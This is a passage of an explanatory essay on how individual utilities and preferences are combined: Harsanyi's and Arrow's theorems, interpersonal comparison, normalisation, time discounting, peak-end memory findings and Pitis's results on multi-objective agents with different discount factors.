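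The difference can change which answer wins. Suppose Ann prefers answer X to Y and Y to Z, while Ben prefers Z to Y and Y to X. From their choices, we estimate that each gives 2 to their favourite answer, 0.9 to Y and 0 to their least favourite. X and Z each total 2 and Y totals 1.8, so Y loses. Now suppose we offer them lotteries and find that each considers Y exactly as good as an 80% chance of their favourite and a 20% chance of their least favourite. On the same scale from 0 to 2, Y is then worth 1.6 to each of them, so it wins with a total of 3.2. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding only the second set of numbers.

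The theorem also doesn't justify the weights. The model assumes the same amount of noise in everyone's choices, so it assigns larger utility gaps to a person who chooses more consistently, which gives that person more influence on the average. If Ben cares as much as Ann but clicks more carelessly, he will have less influence than she does.

It is also doubtful that annotators share the same probabilities. Two annotators may both like an answer that recommends a court case because each imagines being the sibling who wins. Asking annotators for their reasons would help detect this. To check the utilities themselves, researchers could ask some annotators to choose between Y for certain and a gamble between X and Z, and see whether the fitted scores predict their choices.

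## Can one person's utility be compared with another's, and which rules need it?

Under Harsanyi's theorem, the aunt still has to decide how much weight to give Ann and Ben. If she wants to treat them equally, she needs to know whether a bicycle means as much to Ann as it does to Ben. Many economists have thought that no evidence could settle this.

### Robbins's objection

In the early twentieth century, economists often argued that taxing the rich to help the poor raises total utility, because people value each extra pound less as they get richer. Lionel Robbins (1932) objected that this principle compares pounds held by the same person, whereas the tax moves pounds from one person to another.

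Economists who disagree about whether a man prefers a loaf of bread to sixpence can ask him or watch what he buys. But Robbins thought no test could settle whether the man gets more satisfaction from his income than his neighbour gets from hers. Neither neighbour can see into the other's mind, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. If someone claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as other people, economists could call the claim hateful, but they couldn't refute it.

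Robbins accepted that economists could keep making such comparisons. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes a 1938 article in which he called his own approach to politics "provisional utilitarianism". He only wanted economists to admit that their justification for assuming people have equal capacities for satisfaction is "more ethical than scientific".

Robbins's standard of evidence seems too strict. We have good reason to think that a man with a kidney stone is suffering more than a woman with an itchy elbow, because of what they say, how they behave and how similar their nervous systems are. But we can rarely work out from this evidence how many times worse the kidney stone is, and a sum of utilities depends on such ratios.

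The difficulty of comparing utilities also depends on what utility stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that comparisons are hardest to justify if utility stands for pleasure, which people can observe only in themselves. If it stands for satisfied preferences, we could count everyone as equally well off when they get what they most want. But then a person content with cheap food and a person satisfied only by caviar would have equal claims to their favourite meals. Resources such as income are easier to compare, though people can do very different things with the same income.

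### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow agreed that adding different people's utilities makes no sense, and in 1951 he asked what a group could do with rankings alone. Majority voting doesn't always work. Suppose three friends are choosing a film:

- Ann prefers the comedy to the thriller and the thriller to the western.
- Ben prefers the thriller to the western and the western to the comedy.
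- Cat prefers the western to the comedy and the comedy to the thriller.

Two of the three prefer the comedy to the thriller, two prefer the thriller to the western, and two prefer the western to the comedy. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Arrow looked for any rule that would do better, and required it to meet five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
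- Social ordering: the result is a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences the group always follows, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) remarks that none of the conditions seems severe on its own.

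One well-known proof uses Condorcet's cycle. A set of people is decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the set does. By weak Pareto, the set of all people is decisive. The proof takes any decisive set with at least two members and splits it in two. Everyone in one part has Ann's ranking of the films, everyone in the other has Ben's, and everyone outside the set has Cat's.

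1. Both parts prefer the thriller to the western, so the group does too.
2. If the group prefers the comedy to the western, it has sided with Ann's part against everyone else.
3. If it doesn't, the western is at least as good as the comedy. The thriller must then beat the comedy, and the group has sided with Ben's part against everyone else.

Independence means that the part that prevailed on this pair of films would do so whatever anyone thought of the third. A short argument extends this to every pair, so that part is decisive. We can keep splitting the decisive set in this way until it contains one person, who is a dictator.

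Rankings leave out how strongly people feel, but replacing them with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities isn't enough to avoid Arrow's theorem. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the theorem still holds if different people's utility scales aren't comparable. Independence lets the rule use only each person's utilities for the two options it is ranking. If Ann's are 1 and 0, we could rewrite them as 100 and 99, or as 7 and 2, by changing the unit and zero of her scale. The two numbers therefore show only which option she prefers. We could tell whether the gap between them is large only by comparing it with a gap involving a third option or with someone else's gap.

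A group that wants to use strength of preference therefore has to compare people's utilities or drop independence.

### What each rule needs to know

Sen applied Stevens's test for scales to people's utilities, accepting a rule only if its ranking stays the same under every change to the numbers that doesn't alter what they represent.

Suppose Ann and Ben have these utilities under three plans.

| Plan | Ann | Ben | Lowest | Sum | Product |
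|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Q | 9 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 18 |
| R | 12 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 12 |

Maximin selects the plan with the highest minimum, which is P. Maximizing the sum selects R, and maximizing the product selects Q. Economists call the product Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. The next table shows which plan each rule selects after changes to the numbers.

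| Change | Maximin | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | R | Q |
| Divide Ann's utilities by 4 | Q | P | Q |
| Add 10 to Ben's utilities | R | R | R |
| Replace every utility with its logarithm to base 2 | P | Q | P |

Only the product gives the same answer when we change Ann's unit, because this multiplies every product by the same number. Only the sum gives the same answer when we move Ben's zero, because this adds the same amount to every total. Only maximin gives the same answer when we take logarithms of all six utilities, because this preserves their order and so doesn't affect who is worst off.

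The general results look like this, with most of the cases taken from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| What we can compare | Changes that make no difference | Rules this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own ranking | A separate increasing function for each person | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Each person's own gains and losses | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
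| Who is better off | The same increasing function for everyone | Maximin, leximin |
| Whose gain is larger | The same multiplier for everyone, separate constants | Weighted sums |
| Both of these | The same multiplier and constant for everyone | All of these, and mixtures such as the average plus the minimum |
| Each person's utility as a proportion of their other utilities | A separate multiplier for each person, no constants | Products, if all utilities are positive |
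| Everything, including who is above zero | The same multiplier for everyone, no constants | All of these, and sums of square roots |

Leximin refines maximin by comparing the worst-off people first, then the next worst-off if those are tied, and so on (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004, *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*). If we add Cat, who has a utility of 0 under every plan, maximin ranks P, Q and R as equally good, even though the choice doesn't affect Cat. Leximin still chooses P. But leximin is not continuous. It ranks utilities of 1 and 9 above 1 and 5, yet raising the 1 in the second pair by any amount reverses the ranking.

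We can use the product even when we can't compare Ann's unit with Ben's, but each of them needs a meaningful zero. Nash was studying bargaining, so he could set each person's zero at what they would get without a deal. If Ann and Ben aren't bargaining, someone has to choose the zeros, and that choice can change the answer. Adding 10 to Ben's utilities changed it from Q to R. The product also violates Harsanyi's conditions, as the previous section explained.

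### The case against plain sums

Even if we can compare gains, it doesn't follow that we should add them. In the example, the plan with the largest sum leaves Ben with 1.

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians wrongly apply to society a way of choosing that suits a single person. Someone who has a tooth drilled to avoid a worse toothache later is better off overall. But if Ann has to go through something painful so that Ben avoids something worse, Ben's relief doesn't compensate Ann for her pain. Philosophers call this point the separateness of persons.

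Rawls proposed that we choose principles for society as if we didn't know which position in it we would occupy. He thought we would then make the worst position as good as possible. (He measured positions by income, opportunities and other generally useful goods, so maximin applied to utilities is only a relative of his view.)

Harsanyi replied that it would be irrational to plan as if the worst were certain to happen. Suppose one policy gives one person a utility of 1 and 999 people a utility of 100, while another gives everyone 1.01. Maximin selects the second policy. But someone with an equal chance of being each of these people would be foolish to give up a 99.9% chance of 100 to avoid a 0.1% chance of being worse off by 0.01.

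Prioritarianism is more moderate than maximin, because enough benefits to others can outweigh the priority it gives to people who are worse off. One family of prioritarian rules, named after Serge Kolm and Robert Pollak, ranks plans by

−exp(−γu₁) − exp(−γu₂) − … − exp(−γuₙ),

where uᵢ is the utility of person i. This is the soft minimum from the taxi example, with people in place of objectives. Blackorby and Bossert note that it approaches the plain sum as γ approaches 0, and maximin as γ grows without limit. It selects R when γ is 0.1, Q when γ is 0.2 and P when γ is 0.3. A prioritarian therefore has to decide how much priority to give, and small differences can change the result.

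Utilitarians have a good reply to the argument from separateness. Moving from R to P takes 8 from Ann and gives 3 to Ben, and nobody compensates Ann either. The same complaint applies to any rule that sometimes lets one person lose so that another can gain, including maximin and prioritarianism. We therefore can't choose between these rules on the basis of the separateness of persons alone. To favour P, we need the further claim that Ben's interests are more urgent because he is worse off.

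Utilitarians can also say that this claim seems obvious only because we confuse utility with money. An extra £1,000 usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, and the sum of utilities already reflects this. If the numbers are utilities, Ann's extra 8 is by assumption more than twice as large a benefit as Ben's 3. Prioritarians can accept this and still think Ben should come first, but intuitions about money then give their view little support.

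### Putting everyone on the same scale

We could adopt a convention that puts everyone's utilities on the same scale, without finding evidence about whose gain is larger. Range normalisation sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. Adding the results gives relative utilitarianism, for which the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave a set of axioms in 1999. Variance normalisation instead divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that this is the best statistical normalisation method.

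The two methods can disagree. Suppose two people are choosing among four options.

| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total after range normalisation | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total after variance normalisation | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2 | 0 |

Both people's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation does not change them and selects Y. The standard deviation is 0.42 for person 1 and 0.5 for person 2. Dividing by these gives X a total of 1/0.42 = 2.38 and Y a total of 0.1/0.42 + 1/0.5 = 2.24, so variance normalisation selects X. Person 1 gets more weight because only one option stands out for them, while person 2's options divide evenly into good and bad.

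MacAskill and colleagues think normalisation should give everyone an equal say. They mostly discuss moral theories that someone is unsure about, but they expect their arguments to apply to people too. In one example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in an absolutist theory that treats every lie as utterly wrong. Under range normalisation, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, which seems absurd. Similarly, a person who regards every option as either perfect or terrible would have far too much influence over a group.

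MacAskill and colleagues also give two formal arguments. One treats a person's utilities for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. The points for people who are indifferent between all the options lie on a straight line. These people have no influence, so distance from the line is a natural measure of influence. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's utilities. But measuring distance by the largest difference on any single option gives range normalisation instead. They prefer ordinary distance but accept that this choice isn't obviously right.

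The other argument, which seems better, is based on how much a person expects to gain from slightly more influence. The chance that this changes the group's choice between two options is proportional to the gap between them on the person's normalised scale. If the choice changes, the person gains an amount equal to that gap, so the expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap between options is twice the variance, so equalising the variances gives everyone the same expected gain.

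### Which options are on the list

Both methods violate independence of irrelevant alternatives because they use the other options to set each person's scale. This is how they avoid Arrow's theorem, but it means the choice between X and Y can depend on options nobody would choose.

For example, W is worth 0 to both people, but removing it changes the variance-normalised totals to 2.22 for X and 2.34 for Y, so Y wins instead of X. Listing X twice also makes Y win, with 2.25 to X's 2.11. Neither change affects range normalisation, but adding a fifth option worth 0 to person 1 and −1 to person 2 reverses its choice. Person 2's utilities now run from −1 to 1, so their gap between X and Y counts for half as much as before, and X wins with 1.5 to Y's 1.1.

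Dhillon and Mertens accept a weaker form of independence, in which removing an option must not change the result if some lottery over the remaining options is exactly as good for everyone. Duplicates meet this condition, so removing them must not change the result. The option that reversed the range result doesn't meet it, because it is worse for person 2 than every other option.

If utilities are normalised separately for each choice, a group's choices can also form a cycle. With only two options, every such method must treat everyone who prefers the same option alike, so it amounts to a majority vote. Ann, Ben and Cat would then choose the comedy over the thriller, the thriller over the western and the western over the comedy.

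MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend normalising over every option that might ever come up, weighted by how likely it is. This fixes each person's weight in advance, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, and prevents cycles. It also allows some decisions to matter more to one person than to another. But nobody has a complete list of these options or agreed probabilities for them. MacAskill and colleagues reply that they are describing the correct choice, not a practical way to find it. That is a reasonable aim for a philosophical theory, but a committee making an actual decision will still need to choose a list.

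People can also exploit normalisation by lying. Person 2 prefers Y to X, but Y loses under variance normalisation. If person 2 pretends that Z is worth 0, their standard deviation falls to 0.43, Y's total rises to 2.55, and Y wins. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes related work with the same three philosophers, points out that every normalisation that respects Pareto and has no dictator is vulnerable to lying.

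Giving people an equal say is also different from giving their welfare equal concern. Suppose Ann urgently needs a meal and Ben mildly prefers a different restaurant. With only these two options, normalisation gives Ann's need and Ben's preference the same weight. A broader list of options would help, because Ann's hunger would still matter more to her than most other things that might happen. But if Ben's feelings about everything are mild, normalisation scales them up to match hers. This may be fair in a vote, where we want people to have equal power whatever they feel, but it isn't evidence that Ben gains as much as Ann.

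### Does well-being come in amounts?

So far, we have mostly compared plans for a fixed group of people, which requires only their gains and losses. Moving from P to R gives Ann 8 more and Ben 3 less, a net gain of 5 wherever we set the zero on each person's scale. Nebel asks whether their well-being also has a sum, as the masses of two bricks do.

We can add masses because physically combining two objects, such as bricks, gives a mass equal to the sum of theirs. This works because combining objects satisfies certain axioms. For example, adding the same brick to both sides of a balance never changes which side is heavier, and enough copies of a small object will outweigh any large one. When the axioms hold, choosing a unit fixes every object's mass. Zero is fixed regardless of the unit, as the mass of anything that makes no difference when added.

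To add well-being in the same sense, we need something that corresponds to putting bricks together. Nebel considers several candidates:

- We could combine parts of different people's lives into one longer life and ask how good it would be to live. This requires well-being to add up over time within a single life, which many philosophers doubt.
- We could put lives side by side in a population. If we then ask how good the population is, addition works only if the best population is always the one with the largest total. Egalitarians deny this, although many of them still want to talk about total well-being. If we ask instead how much well-being the population contains, we have assumed that there are such amounts.
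- We could imagine one person living several whole lives in a row, such as Britney Spears's and then Napoleon's. It isn't clear that anyone could survive from one life to the next. Addition would also imply that anyone with a good life should want to repeat it as many times as possible, which many people wouldn't.
- We could combine the basic facts that make people's lives go well, replacing any that interact with equally good ones that don't. This avoids many of the other problems, but it requires a single person who could have equally good, non-interacting versions of everything that is good for everybody. That may be impossible if the most important goods depend on how a whole life fits together.

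Whether utilities can be compared between people matters most when the number of people can vary. To know whether an extra person raises the total, we need to know whether that person's life is above or below zero. If utilities have a common unit but no meaningful zero, and our ranking can't depend on where we put the zero, a few modest assumptions imply that adding people is good exactly when their lives are better than average. A world where everyone is in agony would then get better if we added people in slightly less agony. Nebel and many others find this unacceptable.

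Choosing a zero for well-being, such as the value of a life that is neither good nor bad at any time, doesn't show that a person at that level has no well-being, just as calling the freezing point of water zero doesn't show that ice has no temperature.

Nebel thinks that whether well-being can be summed depends on what makes a life go well, and he is unsure of the answer. People who think that only pleasure matters, and that moments of pleasure add up, can easily accept the proposal about longer lives, but anyone who thinks a good life is more than a collection of good moments will need another account of what the total is.

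## How should good and bad at different times be combined?

People who add up the well-being of a population usually work out how well each life goes first. Economists have a standard formula for this, which values a stream of outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on at

U = u(x₁) + δu(x₂) + δ²u(x₃) + …

Here x₁ is what happens in the first period, u gives the utility of a single period, and δ is the discount factor. This is the discounted sum from reinforcement learning, with utilities in place of rewards.

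### What the discounting formula assumes

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans worked out which preferences fit this formula. Two of his conditions do most of the work.

The first is separability over time. As *Time discounting under uncertainty* (2019) defines it, a person's preferences about today and tomorrow don't depend on what happens from the third day on. Someone violates this condition if they prefer pasta tonight and curry tomorrow, but would swap the two if the third dinner were also curry.

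The second is stationarity. In *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2015), this means that putting the same first period in front of two streams doesn't change which one is better. So someone who would rather start a nursing career than a teaching career today would still prefer nursing if a year of travel came first.

Separability lets us write the value of a stream as v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + …, but each period can have its own value function. A person could, for example, care about food only in even-numbered years. Stationarity rules this out because it requires the ranking of streams to stay the same when we add the same first period to all of them. Adding that period moves every outcome one period later, so a stream's value becomes v₂(x₁) + v₃(x₂) + … plus a constant. Two sums that give the same ranking can differ only by a common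 multiplier and added constants. If we call the multiplier δ and write u for v₁, then v₂ is δu, v₃ is δ²u, and so on, apart from added constants. The preferences determine δ exactly and u up to a positive affine transformation.

(The temporal indifference axiom for Markov rewards is more permissive, because it allows a different discount factor after each step.)

People's preferences can satisfy separability without stationarity. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30 days. A separate weight for each day fits these choices, but a constant discount factor doesn't, because both choices involve waiting one day for an extra £10.

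### Remembered pain is not a sum

The formula also assumes that people care about every period. When they look back on an experience, they seem to ignore much of it.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial, with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds and continued for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most students still found unpleasant. Half the students had the long trial first. They all expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

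The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, so nobody trying to minimise total pain would choose it, but 22 of the 32 students did. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 were almost evenly split. In a replication, 24 of 37 people chose it.

Kahneman's explanation is that people remember an unpleasant episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last moment. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) report in *Back to Bentham?* that discomfort among those 21 students averaged 8.5 out of 14 after 60 seconds of the long trial and 4.4 at the end. If the worst moment was also about 8.5, this average was 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one.

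Researchers found a similar pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. In one study, patients' overall ratings correlated 0.67 with the peak-end average and only 0.03 with the procedure's length. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a later randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was less painful than what came before.

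| | Standard procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The effect on memory is small but convincing. The evidence that a better ending brings patients back is weak, because the difference in return rates could easily be chance. The difference became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for three factors, which they had picked because those factors predicted returning in the same data.

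The trial also suggests that the peak-end rule is too simple. Average pain predicted patients' memories better (a correlation of 0.56) than peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) alone. But duration again had little effect (0.10). *Mental effort and discomfort* reports similar results for a demanding mental task, where people's peak, final and average discomfort predicted what they remembered but their total discomfort didn't.

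If we assume that people add up rewards when they judge a whole episode, we can learn the wrong rewards from their judgements. In an earlier experiment that Kahneman and Fredrickson describe, people read records of someone else's discomfort, rated every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less bad than 2, 5, 8. Under that assumption, the extra five minutes of discomfort would have had a positive reward.

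### Conditions for adding up moments

The badness of pain could still be a sum despite these results, because the participants may have been making a mistake. Kahneman and colleagues think they were. They doubt that the students would have kept their hands in the water if someone had offered them a towel after 60 seconds. When people see the records of a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always choose the short one.

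Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin therefore asked when we should add. They start from a record of how good or bad each moment felt, and put three conditions on the total:

- Adding a neutral stretch, which feels neither good nor bad, makes no difference.
- Making a moment better never makes the total worse.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total makes the whole episode better, whatever comes before and after it.

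They prove that these conditions hold if and only if the total is the sum over time of a value for each moment, where neutral moments have value 0 and better moments never have lower values than worse ones. The third condition is separability again.

The ratings of moments only need to be in the right order and have a true zero, because comparing durations shows how much each rating should count. Suppose one minute of pain rated 8 is as bad as three minutes of pain rated 4. Then each moment of the first pain counts three times as much as a moment of the second, even though its rating is only twice as high. Joining stretches of experience plays the same role in this measurement as putting bricks together on a balance does in measuring weight.

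Separability is more plausible for experiences than for activities. Whether you should spend the afternoon taking a strenuous walk or reading depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer, so the values of activities don't add. But if you enjoy the walk less because you are tired from tennis, the record of your experience already includes that.

The total for an episode doesn't discount later moments. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argue that people discount when they look ahead from a particular date, whereas the total isn't assessed from any date. They also limit their theory to cases where someone has already decided that experience is what matters. *Back to Kahneman* argues that episodes that meet the theory's conditions may be hard to find.

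### The shape of a life

The philosopher David Velleman denies that we can add up moments to find the value of a life. *Well-Being and Time* compares a life that improves from a deprived childhood to a happy retirement with one that steadily declines from a blissful childhood to misery. Most people think the improving life is better, even if both lives contain the same amounts of momentary well-being in opposite orders.

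This preference rules out a plain sum, but not a weighted one. Suppose one life has a childhood worth 2 and an adulthood worth 8, and another has a childhood worth 8 and an adulthood worth 2. If adulthood counts double, the first life is worth 18 and the second 12. The philosopher Michael Slote similarly held that some periods of life matter more than others.

Velleman replies that people don't care about timing itself. A politician who could have ten years of success in his thirties or his fifties, and knew nothing else about his life, would probably be indifferent. He would care if he learned that the later success would result from years of effort or that the early success would come before a collapse.

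Velleman compares two lives in which a politician struggles for years. In one he finally wins high office, and in the other he wins the lottery and retires. Even if his well-being at every moment is the same in both lives, his struggle achieves something only in the first. If the first life is better for him, no formula that uses only the levels of well-being and their dates can be right, however it weights them.

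The colonoscopy results are some reason to distrust intuitions about improving lives. If people judge a medical procedure largely by how it ends, they may judge an imaginary life the same way. But people usually drop the preference for more pain when they see both records, while many still prefer the improving life after they are told that the sums are equal. The lottery example also avoids this objection, because both lives end equally well.

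Defenders of adding can try to include the story of a life in the value of its moments. *A new well-being atomism* (2022) argues that the value of a life depends only on the value of its moments, given a suitable account of what makes a moment good. The philosopher John Broome suggests that when someone completes a long project, this may mean that the earlier work was good for them at the time. In a review of Broome's book *Weighing Lives*, Garrett Cullity objects that Nelson Mandela's triumph over adversity may have made his life better, but it is hard to believe that it made prison good for him while he was there. And if we have to know how good the whole life was before we can value the years in prison, we learn nothing new by adding up the years. Redescribing outcomes raised the same problem for organic unities.

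Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, recommends adding up well-being over a life as a default, until someone gives a good reason to do otherwise, but says the arguments for this are much less convincing than those for adding across people. The default seems sensible for comparing treatments that would give a patient two or five more years of similar life, but it is a poor guide to whether someone should abandon a novel after ten years' work.

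### Long lives and short lives

Adding up the good and bad within each person's life is different from adding up how well a whole country is doing each year. Broome accepts that we can value each person's life separately and then combine the results, but in *The value of living longer* he denies that we can do the same with each year.

In Broome's example, two countries each have two people alive at any time, and everyone is equally well off. People in the first country live twice as long as people in the second. The two countries look the same as each other in any given year, so if years were separable, the countries would be equally good. Broome thinks the first is better because its people live longer.

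A sum over lives can still give this result if its zero is set suitably. In *Weighing Lives*, Broome adds up each person's well-being over time, subtracts the lifetime total at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, and then sums across people. Suppose a year of life is worth 1 and this neutral total is 20. Over 80 years, the first country has two people living 80 years each, and the second has four people living 40 years each. The first country's sum is 120 and the second's is 80.

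| | Sum of all years | Value after subtracting 20 for each life |
|---|---|---|
| Two lives of 80 years | 160 | 2 × 60 = 120 |
| Four lives of 40 years | 160 | 4 × 20 = 80 |

If the neutral total were 0, the countries would tie. Some people might accept this because they think only the experiences matter, not who has them. Broome admits this view is possible but finds it implausible.

### Why the work never gets done

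Adding becomes harder when people, or one person's goals, have different discount factors. Pitis describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5, and the play objective has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3, and the work objective has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

| Plan | Value today |
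|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The agent's best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Playing today gains 0.5 and loses 0.3. Seen from today, playing tomorrow as well would gain only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. But when tomorrow comes, playing that day gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, so the agent puts off work again, and keeps doing so every day. It ends up playing forever, the worst of the four plans.

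Pitis proves that this problem is general. No way of combining objectives meets all of these conditions:

- Harsanyi's three assumptions hold, with objectives in place of people.
- Each objective and the combination are dynamically consistent, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions are the same as tomorrow's.
- The method works for any objectives, whatever their discount factors, and never ignores one completely.

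The proof calculates the same quantity in two ways. Suppose two futures both start tomorrow, after the same day today. Let D₁ be how much better the first future is for objective 1, and D₂ how much better it is for objective 2, both as judged tomorrow. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combination has fixed weights w₁ and w₂. If we combine the objectives first and then discount by the combination's own factor γ, the difference between the futures is worth

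γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

today. If we discount each objective by its own factor first and then combine them, it is worth

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

These have to be equal for every pair of futures. We can mix futures in lotteries to find a pair with equal value under objective 2 but not under objective 1. Then D₂ is 0, and γ must equal γ₁. Similarly, a pair with equal value only under objective 1 shows that γ must equal γ₂. So the conditions can all hold only if the two objectives have the same discount factor.

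### Letting the weights change

Pitis solves the problem by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. If work and play both start with a weight of 1, they have weights of 0.9 and 0.5 on the second day. Work is then worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as the agent expected the day before, so it starts work and keeps working.

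The agent needs to remember only one extra number for each objective, not its whole history. But its reward is no longer Markov in terms of the original objectives, because a day of play is worth less on the second day than on the first. Developers who add rewards with different discount factors therefore can't fix this just by choosing better fixed weights.

The drawback is that the first day's preferences continue to determine later choices. The ratio of work's weight to play's grows by a factor of 1.8 every day, reaching 357 to 1 after ten days. This may be right for someone who wants to stick to a plan, but it is much less attractive if the objectives belong to different people, or if what they want might change. Pitis argues that people today shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

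As a compromise, Pitis proposes historical discounting, which keeps pulling the weights back towards their current starting values. The new weight for each objective is

η × (old weight × its discount factor / the combined discount factor) + (1 − η) × starting weight,

where η is between 0 and 1. If η is 1, the first day's plan binds forever, and if η is 0, every day starts afresh. Suppose η is 0.95 and the combined discount factor is 0.9. Work's weight stays at 1, while play's falls to 0.58 on the second day and 0.35 on the third, then settles at about 0.11. That is low enough to keep the agent working, but the past no longer drives the weight to zero.

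Pitis tested this on an agent whose tastes shift gradually over the first ten days, from playing every day to playing one day in every ten.

| η | What the agent does | Value by the first day's standards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every tenth day | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.105 |
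| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the agent eventually adapts to its new tastes and still gets nearly all the value of the original plan, because the first day's preferences give almost no weight to anything after 50 days. However, the method doesn't determine which η to use, and an agent that takes 50 days to respond to a change may be too slow.

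### Impatient Ann and patient Ben

A similar conflict arises in groups whose members all share the same outcomes. Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if the members differ at all in how they discount, every method of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator is inconsistent over time. According to *Collective Time Preferences*, this is true even if everyone gets the same utility from what happens in each period.

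Suppose Ann has a discount factor of 0.5 and Ben has one of 0.9, and they average their utilities. They can share a treat worth 10 now or wait a year for one worth 13.

| | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 13 in one year | 6.5 | 11.7 | 9.1 |
| 10 in ten years | 0.01 | 3.49 | 1.75 |
| 13 in eleven years | 0.01 | 4.08 | 2.04 |

Given a choice between an earlier treat and a later one, Ann would always take the earlier one and Ben would always wait. As a couple, they take the earlier treat if it is available now, but plan to wait if it is ten years away, because Ann hardly cares about treats that far off. When the ten years have passed, they will change their minds and take the earlier treat, even though each of them is consistent alone.

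Jackson and Yariv show that adding utilities always produces this bias towards the present when discount factors differ. When they had people in a laboratory choose on behalf of others, three quarters of the choosers showed the same bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. We would expect such choices from someone trying to be fair to people who discount differently, although they would usually look like weakness of will.

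Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a group can be consistent if it gives up time invariance. A group's preferences are time-invariant if they depend only on how far in the future things are, not on the calendar date. Ann and Ben could agree to judge everything from the day they met. Ten years later, Ann's weight would be much lower than Ben's, and they would wait for the larger treat as planned. This is the same solution as Pitis's changing weights, and it has the same drawback, since Ann might reasonably ask why she counts for so much less. Millner and Heal argue that people's own choices can't settle whether a group should be consistent or time-invariant, because someone with a constant discount factor is always both.

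### Generations without end

Discounting is most controversial when the later benefits and harms fall on other people. At a discount of 2% a year, one death today outweighs about 24,000 deaths 500 years from now. Frank Ramsey, who studied how much a nation should save, argued in 1928 that it was ethically indefensible to count enjoyments for less just because they come later.

But if there is no last generation, undiscounted totals may be infinite. A future in which every generation has a well-being of 2 is obviously better than one in which every generation has a well-being of 1, but both have an infinite total.

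One solution is to compare long-run averages, as reinforcement learning researchers often do for tasks that never end. This correctly ranks the second future above the first. However, *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) points out that improving any single period doesn't change the average. Two futures have the same long-run average if they differ only in that one starts with a thousand years of misery. Pitis's agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it chooses a fixed daily routine for its long-run value, it works every day, although playing only on the first day would improve that day without making later days worse.

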